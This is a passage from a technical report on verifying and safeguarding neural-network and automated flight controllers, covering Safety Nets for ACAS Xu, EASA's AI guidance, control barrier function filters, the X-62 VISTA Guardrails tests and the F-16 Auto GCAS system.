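The verification first used DeepPoly, which quickly computes an outer limit on the network's outputs over a box. That limit may include outputs the network never gives, so DeepPoly sometimes fails to confirm a box where the network's outputs are acceptable. The verification then applied two slower, more precise tools, one of them *Reluplex*, to the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. For any box still unconfirmed, the system used the table instead, which took some memory but did not reduce safety.

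Since the proof covers whole boxes, it also applies to states between the grid points. However, Damour and colleagues verified 304,000 boxes for only one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder, with no time left until the loss of vertical separation. In their two best designs, the network agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. The safety nets took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes, but the networks took up about 122 and 218 megabytes. Even the smaller system was slightly above the roughly 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues had allowed for older avionics.

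### Checking every point on the grid

Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, test single points instead of boxes. Their program runs the network at every grid point, compares the network's advisory with the table's, and stores the table's advisory wherever the two differ. This method is simple enough to cover all the times and previous advisories in the simplified open-source systems HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

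Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same points. The networks only have to reproduce a finite table, so memorising it is the aim. In most machine learning this would be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its training data and then fail on new inputs. The researchers tried three activation functions (the functions that transform the signal at each node), several network sizes and two ways of presenting the answers, and trained each combination five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes generally worked best.

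A network can learn all the scores in the table, or it can learn only which advisory is best, with a target of 1 for that advisory and 0 for the others. For the smaller vertical networks, learning only the best advisory cut the share of states that needed a stored entry by a factor of ten or more. However, a network trained this way no longer produces meaningful scores. This does not affect HCAS and VCAS, which only issue the best advisory. The full ACAS Xu combines scores from several possible states, so a Safety Net built this way would need another method of handling uncertain sensors.

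The final systems have the following sizes. A mebibyte (MiB) is about 1.05 million bytes, and the last row is calculated from the number of grid points.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
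| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of the best advisories, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with 4,096 MiB, their minimum for a table-based ACAS X. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than that and the vertical one about 18 times smaller, but HCAS and VCAS are themselves much smaller than ACAS X. Since these Safety Nets return only the best advisory at each grid point, a plain list with one byte per point would give the same advisories with no neural network to certify. The last row shows that this list would use less than half the memory of the horizontal Safety Net and less than a sixth of the memory of the vertical one.

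The comparison could be different for a full system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, so a plain list would need 1.2 gigabytes per part. If a network were right in 99.65 per cent of those states, the exceptions would fit into roughly 90 megabytes, at 21 bytes for five inputs and an advisory. Nobody yet knows whether a small network can be that accurate on the full table. Christensen and colleagues also estimate that a more compact format for the stored entries would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They present the work as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified product.

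Both systems are fast enough to use in flight. On an ordinary workstation processor, the horizontal system took about 20 microseconds per answer and the vertical one about 46. An aircraft's computer could be much slower and still produce an answer well within a second.

### What happens between the grid points

An aircraft's state rarely falls exactly on a grid point. The original table-based system interpolates by blending the scores of the surrounding points. The new Safety Nets instead round the state to the nearest grid point and return the answer for that point. The guarantee of 100 per cent agreement with the table therefore holds after rounding, and rounding can change the advice.

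HCAS has grid points every 9 degrees for the angle to the intruder, so rounding can change the angle by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 9,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of about 700 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. At long range, the grid points are up to 8,000 feet apart. Rounding may still do little harm in most states, because neighbouring points usually share the same best advisory. It matters most near a boundary between two advisories, such as left and right, where a small measurement error could also make the advice flip from one second to the next.

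The boxes of Damour and colleagues cover the space between the grid points, but only for one pair of speeds at one moment. The grid of Christensen and colleagues covers every combination in two simplified systems, but only at the points, and they leave the extension from points to intervals for future work.

### What European guidance requires

Before an aircraft system enters service in Europe, its maker must show the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that it is safe. For conventional software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. A neural network has no pieces that can be traced this way, so EASA has been developing guidance on what evidence could be used instead. The current edition is Issue 2 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, published in March 2024.

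Christensen and colleagues match Safety Nets to the objectives in Issue 2. Objective LM-04 requires the applicant to give a numerical limit on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on the inputs used in testing. For large networks, statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful. For a Safety Net, they argue that the difference is zero, because the test has covered every grid point and the stored entries correct every error. Objectives LM-10 and IMP-11 require checks of the network against its requirements, first on its own and then as part of the finished system. For both, the advisory table serves as the requirement, and the same complete test provides the evidence.

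The argument has merit because the rounding ensures that the network receives only tested inputs. But this moves the difficulty from the network to the rounding, and an applicant would still have to justify the size of the grid steps. A simple range check can detect inputs outside the grid's range, but the designer has to decide what the aircraft does next, much as when the self-correcting layer abstains. The match with the objectives is the researchers' own assessment, not a decision by EASA.

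EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance on 3 June 2026, according to a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). A notice by EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described the draft as the last concept paper planned under the agency's present roadmap. The draft splits LM-04 into one objective to meet before testing and one to meet after it. Christensen and colleagues expect Safety Nets to satisfy the second objective, while the first remains difficult for large networks.

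The draft also extends the guidance to what EASA calls Level 3, in which a system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Issue 2 covers only Level 1, where the system assists a person, and Level 2, where it acts under human oversight. Christensen and colleagues assume a pilot who first judges whether an advisory is safe to follow, which seems to fit these lower levels. An uncrewed aircraft that carried out ACAS Xu's turn advisories by itself would probably belong to Level 3. In that case, only the draft would apply to the kind of aircraft for which Leino and colleagues consider halting unacceptable.

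A concept paper is guidance, and EASA is preparing the rules separately. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act mostly leaves civil aviation to aviation law (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA's replies were still pending and that the second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, was still to come. A company seeking to certify a Safety Net that month would have had to plan around a draft and an unfinished rule.

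### Repairing the network before the flight

Engineers can also change the network itself before it enters service. ART retrains it. Other methods adjust some of a trained network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each node influences the next.

Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, repaired a neural network for a powered lower-leg prosthesis. The network reads the angles and angular velocities of the upper and lower leg and predicts the angle the ankle should take. One type of rule limits how far the ankle may move, and others limit its angle in relation to the sensor readings. The method searches for new weights in one layer of the network that make it obey the rules at a set of sample inputs. Among these, it looks for weights that keep the network close to its training data and differ as little as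 possible from the old ones.

Majd and colleagues prove that the repaired network obeys the rules at every sample used in the repair, but the proof does not cover other inputs. They repaired each network with 150 samples and tested it on another 2,000, and a volunteer then walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes. Such tests can suggest that violations at new inputs are unlikely but can't rule them out, whereas the self-correcting layer checks each input as it arrives. This limit comes from their method rather than from early repair in general, since a successful run of ART also gives a guarantee for all inputs.

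Repairing a network before deployment adds no work in flight. The aircraft runs a network of the same size as before, with no extra program that could itself contain an error. But changing the weights affects the answers for many inputs, so fixing one answer can spoil others. ART's loss of accuracy on the nine networks that were already safe may be an example, although the test could not distinguish damage from improvement. A stored table entry, by contrast, changes the advice for only one grid point or box.

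Engineers can combine the approaches. A better network needs fewer corrections, and a Safety Net stores one fewer entry for each additional answer the network gets right. Leino and colleagues tried training networks with the self-correcting layer already attached, hoping the networks would learn to use it, but found no clear advantage over adding it after training.

The prosthesis also shows a limit of both methods for correction in flight. They choose from a short list of advisories, where sudden changes are normal. An ankle angle can take any value within a range, so there are no scores to reorder, and a correction that makes the angle jump could throw the wearer off balance. Majd and colleagues reject one earlier repair method because it can make a network's output change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

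## How can continuous commands be kept within safe limits?

Repairing a continuous command, such as a throttle setting, a roll rate or the ankle angle of the prosthesis, requires calculating a new value that keeps the plant in its safe set, preferably one close to the controller's original command. Clamping is enough for some safety limits.

### When clamping is enough

Clamping works when the quantity that needs limiting directly follows the command. The load factor of an aircraft is an example. It measures the force that presses the pilot into the seat, in multiples of normal weight (g), and too much of it can make a pilot faint. A simple model of how the load factor *N* responds to a commanded value *u* is

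*Ṅ* = (*u* − *N*)/τ

where *Ṅ* is the rate of change of *N* and τ is a constant that describes how slowly the aircraft responds. In this model the load factor always moves towards the command and slows down as it gets close, so it never passes it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this property to limit the load on a fighter pilot. If the pilot asks for 7 g and the filter clamps the command to 4 g, the load factor rises from 1 g to about 2.9 g after a time τ and 3.85 g after 3τ, but it never exceeds 4 g.

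An ordinary clamp's graph has a sharp corner where the command reaches the limit and the output suddenly stops responding. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth clamps, such as tanh(*u*) for a range of −1 to 1. This turns a command of 3 into 0.995, but it also turns an acceptable 0.5 into 0.46. Designers accept this small distortion when another part of the filter has to calculate derivatives, which do not exist at a corner.

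### Why clamping the throttle does not stop a car

Clamping fails when the limited quantity depends on the accumulated effect of many commands. In the earlier example, the car driving towards a wall is in the safe set only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. If it brakes at *a* = 5 metres per second squared from a speed of *v* = 20 metres per second, the distance *d* to the wall must be at least 40 metres.

The car is now 41 metres from the wall, and the controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The engine can deliver up to 3, so a clamp with a range of −5 to 3 does not change the command. One second later the car is travelling at 22 metres per second with 20 metres left, and it needs more than 48 metres to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 17 metres per second.

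A stricter clamp on the throttle doesn't solve the problem. If the clamp forbids acceleration, the car continues at 20 metres per second and passes the 40-metre point after a twentieth of a second. To stop this car in time, a fixed upper limit would have to be about −4.9, which is almost full braking, and a car with that limit could never drive. The limit therefore has to change with distance and speed.

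### Deriving a limit that moves with the car

A control barrier function provides such a limit. Its value *h* depends on the plant's state and is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, a suitable choice is the margin used earlier, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*, which is the distance that would remain after full braking.

The next step is to find out how the command affects *h*. Let *u* be the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so the rate of change of *h* is

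*ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/*a* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*)

Full braking (*u* = −*a*) keeps the spare distance constant. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared when the speed is 20 metres per second reduces it at a rate of 28 metres per second.

The filter then requires

*ḣ* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The spare distance may shrink quickly when there is plenty of it, but only slowly when there is little, and not at all once it reaches zero. Even if the controller always uses everything the condition allows, *h* falls as *h*(0)*e*<sup>−γ*t*</sup>, which never reaches zero. The general theory allows any function α(*h*) in place of γ*h*, provided that it increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero.

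Inserting the expression for *ḣ* and solving for *u* gives the moving limit:

*u* ≤ *a*(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the highest acceleration this allows at 20 metres per second. Where the formula gives more than the engine can deliver, the limit is 3.

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance *h* | Highest command, γ = 0.5 | Highest command, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 | 3 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 3 |
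| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | 3 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 | 0 |
| 45 m | 5 m | −4.4 | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

A higher γ makes the filter brake later and harder. Both filters command full braking at 40 metres. With γ = 0.5, if the controller keeps commanding more speed, the car still approaches the wall but keeps slowing down. One metre from the wall, it is moving at about half a metre per second.

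The derivation assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but a real filter updates it once per control period. With γ = 2 and a period of one second, the filter lets the car hold its speed when it is 50 metres from the wall. By the next update, the car is 30 metres from the wall and can no longer stop. With a period of 20 milliseconds, the car moves 40 centimetres between updates. As a rule of thumb for this car, γ multiplied by the control period should be well below 1.

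### Finding the nearest safe command

The barrier condition usually allows many commands, and the filter should choose the one closest to what the controller wanted. If *u*<sub>des</sub> is the desired command, the filter solves this problem in every control period:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖²

subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*), with *u* within the actuators' limits

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under conditions that are linear in *u*. The conditions are linear because the state of many machines changes at a rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, so doubling the command doubles its contribution. Standard solvers handle such problems quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach, and adaptive cruise control became one of its common test cases.

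The car has only one command, so the solution is the smaller of the desired command and the moving limit. This makes the filter a clamp whose upper limit depends on the state. At 60 metres with γ = 0.5, it turns a request for 2 into −2.5 and leaves a request for −4 unchanged.

The program is more useful when several commands have to work together. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) considers a car that brakes with its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on dry road. Full braking on both sides stops the car soonest, but the unequal forces can spin it. Equal braking force on both sides keeps the car straight but wastes most of the grip on the dry side. The paper's filter starts from the hardest braking and reduces it only as much as needed to keep the car's rotation and sideways slip within limits.

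In a simplified example, suppose the controller commands 4 kilonewtons of braking on the left and 8 on the right, and the barrier condition currently allows a difference of at most 2. The nearest pair that meets this condition is 5 and 7, but the ice limits braking on the left to 4, so the program chooses 4 and 6. Clamping each brake separately would have left 4 and 8 unchanged, since each value is within its own range.

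### When the program has no solution

Full braking satisfies the condition of the car's barrier function everywhere in the safe set, so the program always has a solution there. For a more complicated machine, though, designers often start from the rule they want to enforce, such as "keep a minimum distance", and that rule alone may not work as a barrier function.

The distance to the wall illustrates this. Its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain the command, because the brakes change the speed first and the distance only later. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, handle a similar rule for cruise control by differentiating it twice. For a stationary wall, and without friction or a minimum gap, their condition becomes

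*u* ≤ −(*p*₁ + *p*₂)*v* + *p*₁*p*₂*d*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are constants that the designer chooses, much like γ.

With both constants set to 1, the condition allows the car to hold its speed of 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres from the wall, even though it should already be braking fully. About 0.36 seconds later, the car is 33 metres away at 19 metres per second, and the condition begins to require braking of more than 5 metres per second squared. The brakes can't deliver that, so no command satisfies both the condition and the actuator limits. If the car brakes fully from that moment, it still hits the wall at about 5.5 metres per second.

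Lower constants can keep the required braking within the car's limit, but they make the filter more conservative. If both constants are 0.25 and the speed never exceeds 20 metres per second, the required braking stays within 5 metres per second squared. However, at 20 metres per second the car must then stay at least 80 metres from the wall, twice its actual stopping distance.

Even a well-chosen setting can fail when conditions change. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) points out that a car usually cannot brake as hard in rain, so a program that always has a solution in sunshine may have none on a rainy day. For example, rain might limit braking to 3 metres per second squared. At 80 metres and 20 metres per second, the condition with both constants at 0.25 requires braking of 5 metres per second squared, so the program has no solution, even though the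 car could stop in 67 metres at the braking limit.

A program may therefore have no solution only because the barrier condition is too strict, even though a collision can still be avoided. The filter has to send some command whether or not a collision is avoidable, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready. For the car in the rain, full braking is an obvious fallback that works.

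Xiao and colleagues note that the program considers only the present moment, so its answer can lead the system into a state where the next program has no solution. They try to prevent this by adding a condition that keeps the system away from such states and is designed never to conflict with the existing conditions. The car's stopping-distance function plays a similar role by making the filter start braking while the brakes are still strong enough.

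Safety limits can also conflict. Suppose the barrier condition for the wall requires a command of −3 or lower, while another condition, meant to protect the car from a truck close behind, requires −2 or higher. No command satisfies both, even though the brakes can satisfy either one alone. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) addresses such conflicts in its case for certifying a military aircraft whose neural network controller has a barrier filter. An applicant would need to show mathematically that the filter can satisfy all its conditions together, and to provide evidence on the vehicle models, the expected disturbances and unusual cases. The paper's argument covers only hazards for which someone has written a safety limit.

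Some limits do not fit the barrier-function method. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite filter that enforces 14 limits at once, including limits on motion, power and temperature. The filter uses barrier functions where it can and switches to a backup for limits that the designers could not write that way, such as those on fuel use.

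### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

The formula for the car's safe set follows from its stopping distance, but such a formula is much harder to find for an aircraft. In principle, engineers can compute the largest possible safe set by solving an equation over all states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues use has eight, so a grid with 100 points for each variable would have 10<sup>16</sup> points.

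The backup set method avoids this calculation. The designer supplies a backup controller, which performs a manoeuvre within the actuator limits, and a backup set, a small group of states known to be safe as long as the backup controller keeps running. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking, and the backup set contains the states in which the car is stationary in front of the wall. During operation, the filter simulates the manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed horizon of *T* seconds. It counts the state as safe if the simulated car breaks no limit and has reached the backup set by the end.

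Let φ<sub>b</sub>(*t*, *x*) be the state that the plant reaches after *t* seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from *x*. If *C*<sub>A</sub> is the constraint set and *C*<sub>b</sub> the backup set, the states that count as safe are

*S* = { *x* : φ<sub>b</sub>(*t*, *x*) is in *C*<sub>A</sub> for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and φ<sub>b</sub>(*T*, *x*) is in *C*<sub>b</sub> }

Starting 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the simulated car stops after four seconds with 20 metres to spare, so the state is safe. If it starts 35 metres away at the same speed, it hits the wall, so that state is unsafe. If the horizon is only three seconds, the car that starts at 60 metres is still moving when the simulation ends, and the filter wrongly counts its state as unsafe. A longer horizon makes *S* larger, but it also takes more computing and gives small errors in the model longer to build up.

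This construction solves the problem of actuator limits. Every state in *S* has at least one safe command, the one that starts the backup manoeuvre, and that command respects the limits by design. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes feasibility as "inherited from the backup controller". The method also adapts to different conditions without a new formula. If the road is known to be wet, the car can simulate braking at 3 instead of 5, and the required distance rises from 40 to 67 metres.

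The safe set depends on how good the backup manoeuvre is. If the backup brakes at only half strength, the car needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40. If the car could steer around the wall but the backup only brakes, the filter does not account for steering. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) relaxes the method by allowing one controller to bring the system to the backup set and another to keep it there, so the first can be more aggressive.

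Finding a valid backup can be difficult. Gacsi and colleagues state three conditions: the backup set must lie within the constraint set, the backup controller must respect the actuator limits, and it must never let the system leave the backup set. They observe that earlier work often relied on physical intuition and did not always check the last condition. Their procedure constructs a small ellipsoid of states around an operating point where the controls are well within their limits, so it works only if such a point exists. For the car on ice, it also assumes that the driver turns the steering wheel slowly. They tested the result only in simulation.

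A filter can combine the simulated manoeuvre with a quadratic program by applying a barrier condition to each point along the predicted path. This requires calculating how a small change in the present state would alter every later point. With eight state variables, the filter must calculate an 8-by-8 table of these sensitivities along the whole path in every control period. It can also check only a finite number of points. If a car moves at 20 metres per second and the points are one second apart, the filter could miss a narrow obstacle in the 20 metres between them, so the points have to be closer together or the limits stricter than necessary.

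### Blending the pilot's command with the backup

Singletary and colleagues keep the simulated backup but do without the quadratic program and the sensitivities. Their filter, called Guardrails, sends a weighted average of two commands:

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*<sub>des</sub> + λ*u*<sub>b</sub>

Here *u*<sub>des</sub> is the command from the pilot or main controller, *u*<sub>b</sub> is the command from the backup controller, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on *h*<sub>I</sub>, the smallest safety margin that the simulated backup manoeuvre would reach:

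λ = *e*<sup>−β max(0, *h*<sub>I</sub>)</sup>

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot's command goes through almost unchanged, but when the margin falls to zero, λ is 1 and the backup has complete control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the filter begins to intervene.

For the car, the smallest margin during full braking is the spare distance *h* from before. Suppose β is 0.1 per metre, the controller asks for 2, and the backup command is −5. At 20 metres per second, the filter then gives these commands:

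| Distance to the wall | Spare distance | Weight λ of the backup | Blended command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 0.002 | 1.98 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| 50 m | 10 m | 0.37 | −0.6 |
| 45 m | 5 m | 0.61 | −2.2 |
| 40 m | 0 m | 1 | −5 |

The blend always produces a command within the actuators' range, because an average of two commands in that range is also in it. It needs only one simulation of the backup per control period and no optimisation. At the edge of the safe set it applies the backup command alone, which keeps the system inside. Singletary and colleagues cite a proof of this for their model.

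The blended filter is much simpler to calculate than the quadratic program, but it also changes commands that were already safe. If a driver 50 metres from the wall is braking at 3 metres per second squared, the quadratic program with γ = 2 leaves the command unchanged. The blended filter increases the braking to about 3.7 metres per second squared, because its weight depends on where the car is and not on the driver's command.

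### Flight tests on a modified F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test new control software. Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, they completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They believe this was the first use of a controller based on barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They had earlier used the same approach to stop a small drone flying at over 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a virtual fence.

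A human pilot flew the aircraft in every test and deliberately tried to break the limits. The pilot used the stick to request a roll rate and a load factor. Guardrails adjusted these two values, and the aircraft's existing software converted the adjusted values into movements of the control surfaces.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which can avoid a virtual fence without crossing a height limit. In a steady level turn with bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the radius is *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *V* is the speed and *g* the acceleration of gravity. At 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank produces 2 g and a radius of about 2.4 kilometres. A 75-degree bank reduces the radius to 1.1 kilometres but produces almost 3.9 g. An aircraft flying straight at the fence has to begin its turn at least one radius away.

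In the first test, the load factor was limited to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding far more than 4 g, and Guardrails clamped the command at 4 g. The measured load factor still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the simple model, which rules out such an overshoot. Singletary and colleagues could have prevented the overshoot by clamping the command at a somewhat lower value or using a better model, but they accepted it to keep the design simple.

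The second test set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling, and then tried to descend through the floor. Throughout the test, the aircraft stayed between the limits and λ remained below 1, so the pilot never lost control completely. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly and the pilot regained full control.

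To avoid crossing the virtual fence, Guardrails had to control roll and load factor together. When the aircraft approached the fence head-on, Guardrails banked it until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but λ stayed close to 1 and the aircraft kept its direction. In later tests the pilot dived towards the fence and the height floor at the same time, and in some of these the load limit was also active. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to avoid the fence. When the pilot turned back for a second attempt and pulled up hard at the floor, the filter allowed the climb but kept the command at 4 g. In the longest reported test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break all three types of limit over ten minutes. The aircraft crossed neither the fence nor the floor, though the load factor again slightly exceeded its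 limit.

These results show that the method can work on a fast aircraft with a pilot who actively opposes it, which simulations alone could not establish. They give much less information about how often it would fail. Even if the 14 test points were independent trials, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The developers evaluated their own system, and Singletary also runs a company that develops safety technology for robots. VISTA can fly under AI control, but these tests used no AI pilot, so they do not show how the filter handles a neural network that changes its commands faster than a person can.

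The guarantee also applies only to the model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass, assumes that the nose always points along the flight path, and ignores wind. It describes the responses of roll and load factor with simple delays. It also has no equation for changes in speed, although the turning radius depends on the square of the speed. An aircraft flying 10 per cent faster than the model assumes needs 21 per cent more room to turn. Singletary and colleagues report rapid losses of speed during some tests and suggest limits on pitch angle and angle of attack as a remedy. They cite theoretical work on other robots in which simple models still gave useful protection, but that does not replace an error bound for this aircraft. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the aircraft's state, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup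 method to cases where these contain errors.

The height test also showed a weakness of blending. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. As it sank, λ rose and the backup pushed it up again. The margin then grew, so λ fell and the pilot's command pushed the aircraft back down. The filter also began to intervene fairly far from the floor, which kept the pilot out of some safe airspace.

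A steeper rise in λ near the limit, or a more forceful backup manoeuvre, would reduce the oscillation but leave the pilot with less control there. Singletary and colleagues chose to accept the oscillation to preserve the pilot's control. They point to *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), which derives a direct formula for filters with a simulated backup, as a first step towards reducing the oscillation without reducing that control.

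## When should a backup controller take over?

The filter tested on the modified F-16 gave the backup a growing share of control as the aircraft approached a limit. In the older Simplex architecture, the backup has either full control or none. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely. Lui Sha, who co-wrote that paper, later described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

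In a Simplex system, nobody has to prove that the main controller is safe, and the backup is usually simple enough to verify. The backup calculates a command in every control period, even when that command isn't used, so it can take over without delay.

When the monitor switches to the backup controller, the main controller's commands no longer reach the plant, but the plant still receives a command in every period. Simplex therefore halts the main controller's function while maintaining output, provided that the switch comes early enough.

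### Switching while the backup can still recover

A backup can keep the plant safe only from certain states, which engineers call recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that looks one control period ahead:

1. It predicts the state the plant will reach if the main controller's command goes through.
2. It checks whether that state is recoverable.
3. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it sends the backup's command instead.

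The backup controller should take over when the main controller's command could move the plant from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. The backup's command always moves the plant from one recoverable state to another, so a plant that starts in a recoverable state remains recoverable, whatever the main controller does.

A car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its backup controller brakes fully at 5 metres per second squared. The control period is a tenth of a second, and the main controller commands a constant speed. At 43 metres from the wall, the monitor allows this, because the car will still be 41 metres away at the next check. At 41 metres it switches to the backup, because the car would otherwise be 39 metres away at the next check, too close to stop. The car then stops one metre short of the wall. A monitor that checked only whether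 the car could stop from its present position would have accepted the command at 41 metres. The car would then have hit the wall at about 3 metres per second, despite full braking from 39 metres.

An artificial pancreas has even less room for a late switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues simulated one in which a neural network sets the insulin dose for a person with type 1 diabetes. The backup can turn the pump off but cannot remove insulin from the body, so the monitor has to reject an excessive dose before delivery, while blood glucose is still normal.

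The backup does not always need to be proven safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an untrusted program can search for escape routes if a trusted monitor checks each one by simulation. If the program fails to find a new safe route, the plant follows the last one that passed the check.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The best-documented Simplex system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots from flying into the ground. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in 2014. The pilot is the main controller, and the backup performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g.

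The system repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would take if it began now and compares it with a stored terrain map. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches the mapped ground.

A fixed minimum height would not work nearly as well. A rough calculation can treat the pull-up as an arc with 4 g of acceleration (the 5 g pull minus the aircraft's weight). An aircraft in a 60-degree dive then loses about 540 metres before it is level if it starts at 400 knots, and about 840 metres at 500 knots. If it has to roll upright first, it loses another 180 metres for each second of rolling at 400 knots. A height limit that suited the fastest, steepest dive would interrupt a lot of ordinary low flying.

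Auto GCAS deliberately acts late. Its designers measured "time available", the time left before a recovery manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and triggered the recovery when they felt they had to. From the pilots' ratings, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds of time available. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so an activation after that point does not count as a nuisance.

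The requirements have an unusual order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, then prevent collisions. The system must not act during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priority was critical to the system's acceptance. During its development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

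Because of the first priority, Auto GCAS also halts its automatic recovery, much as TCAS II halts itself, if a monitor detects a failure in any equipment it depends on. The recovery stays off until the failure has gone, leaving the pilot in control. With a failed inertial navigation unit, for example, the system might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Halting could be fatal for an unconscious pilot, but a sensor failure and a loss of consciousness rarely coincide. A system that acted on bad data could kill an alert pilot on an otherwise normal flight.

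### An unconscious pilot and the count of saves

On 5 May 2016 (the date given in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*), a student pilot in Arizona passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues reconstruct what followed. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As it passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. A recorded voice in the cockpit also warned of the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

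The radio calls and cockpit warnings relied on the pilot to act, and only the system with access to the flight controls could act in his place. On Air France 447, the pilots were the backup, and they had to work out what was wrong after the autopilot disconnected. The F-16's backup does not have to diagnose anything, because it flies the same manoeuvre whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

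The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The two higher totals are undated. Pilots outnumber aircraft by one because one of the F-16s had two seats, as Asia Times reported. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s.

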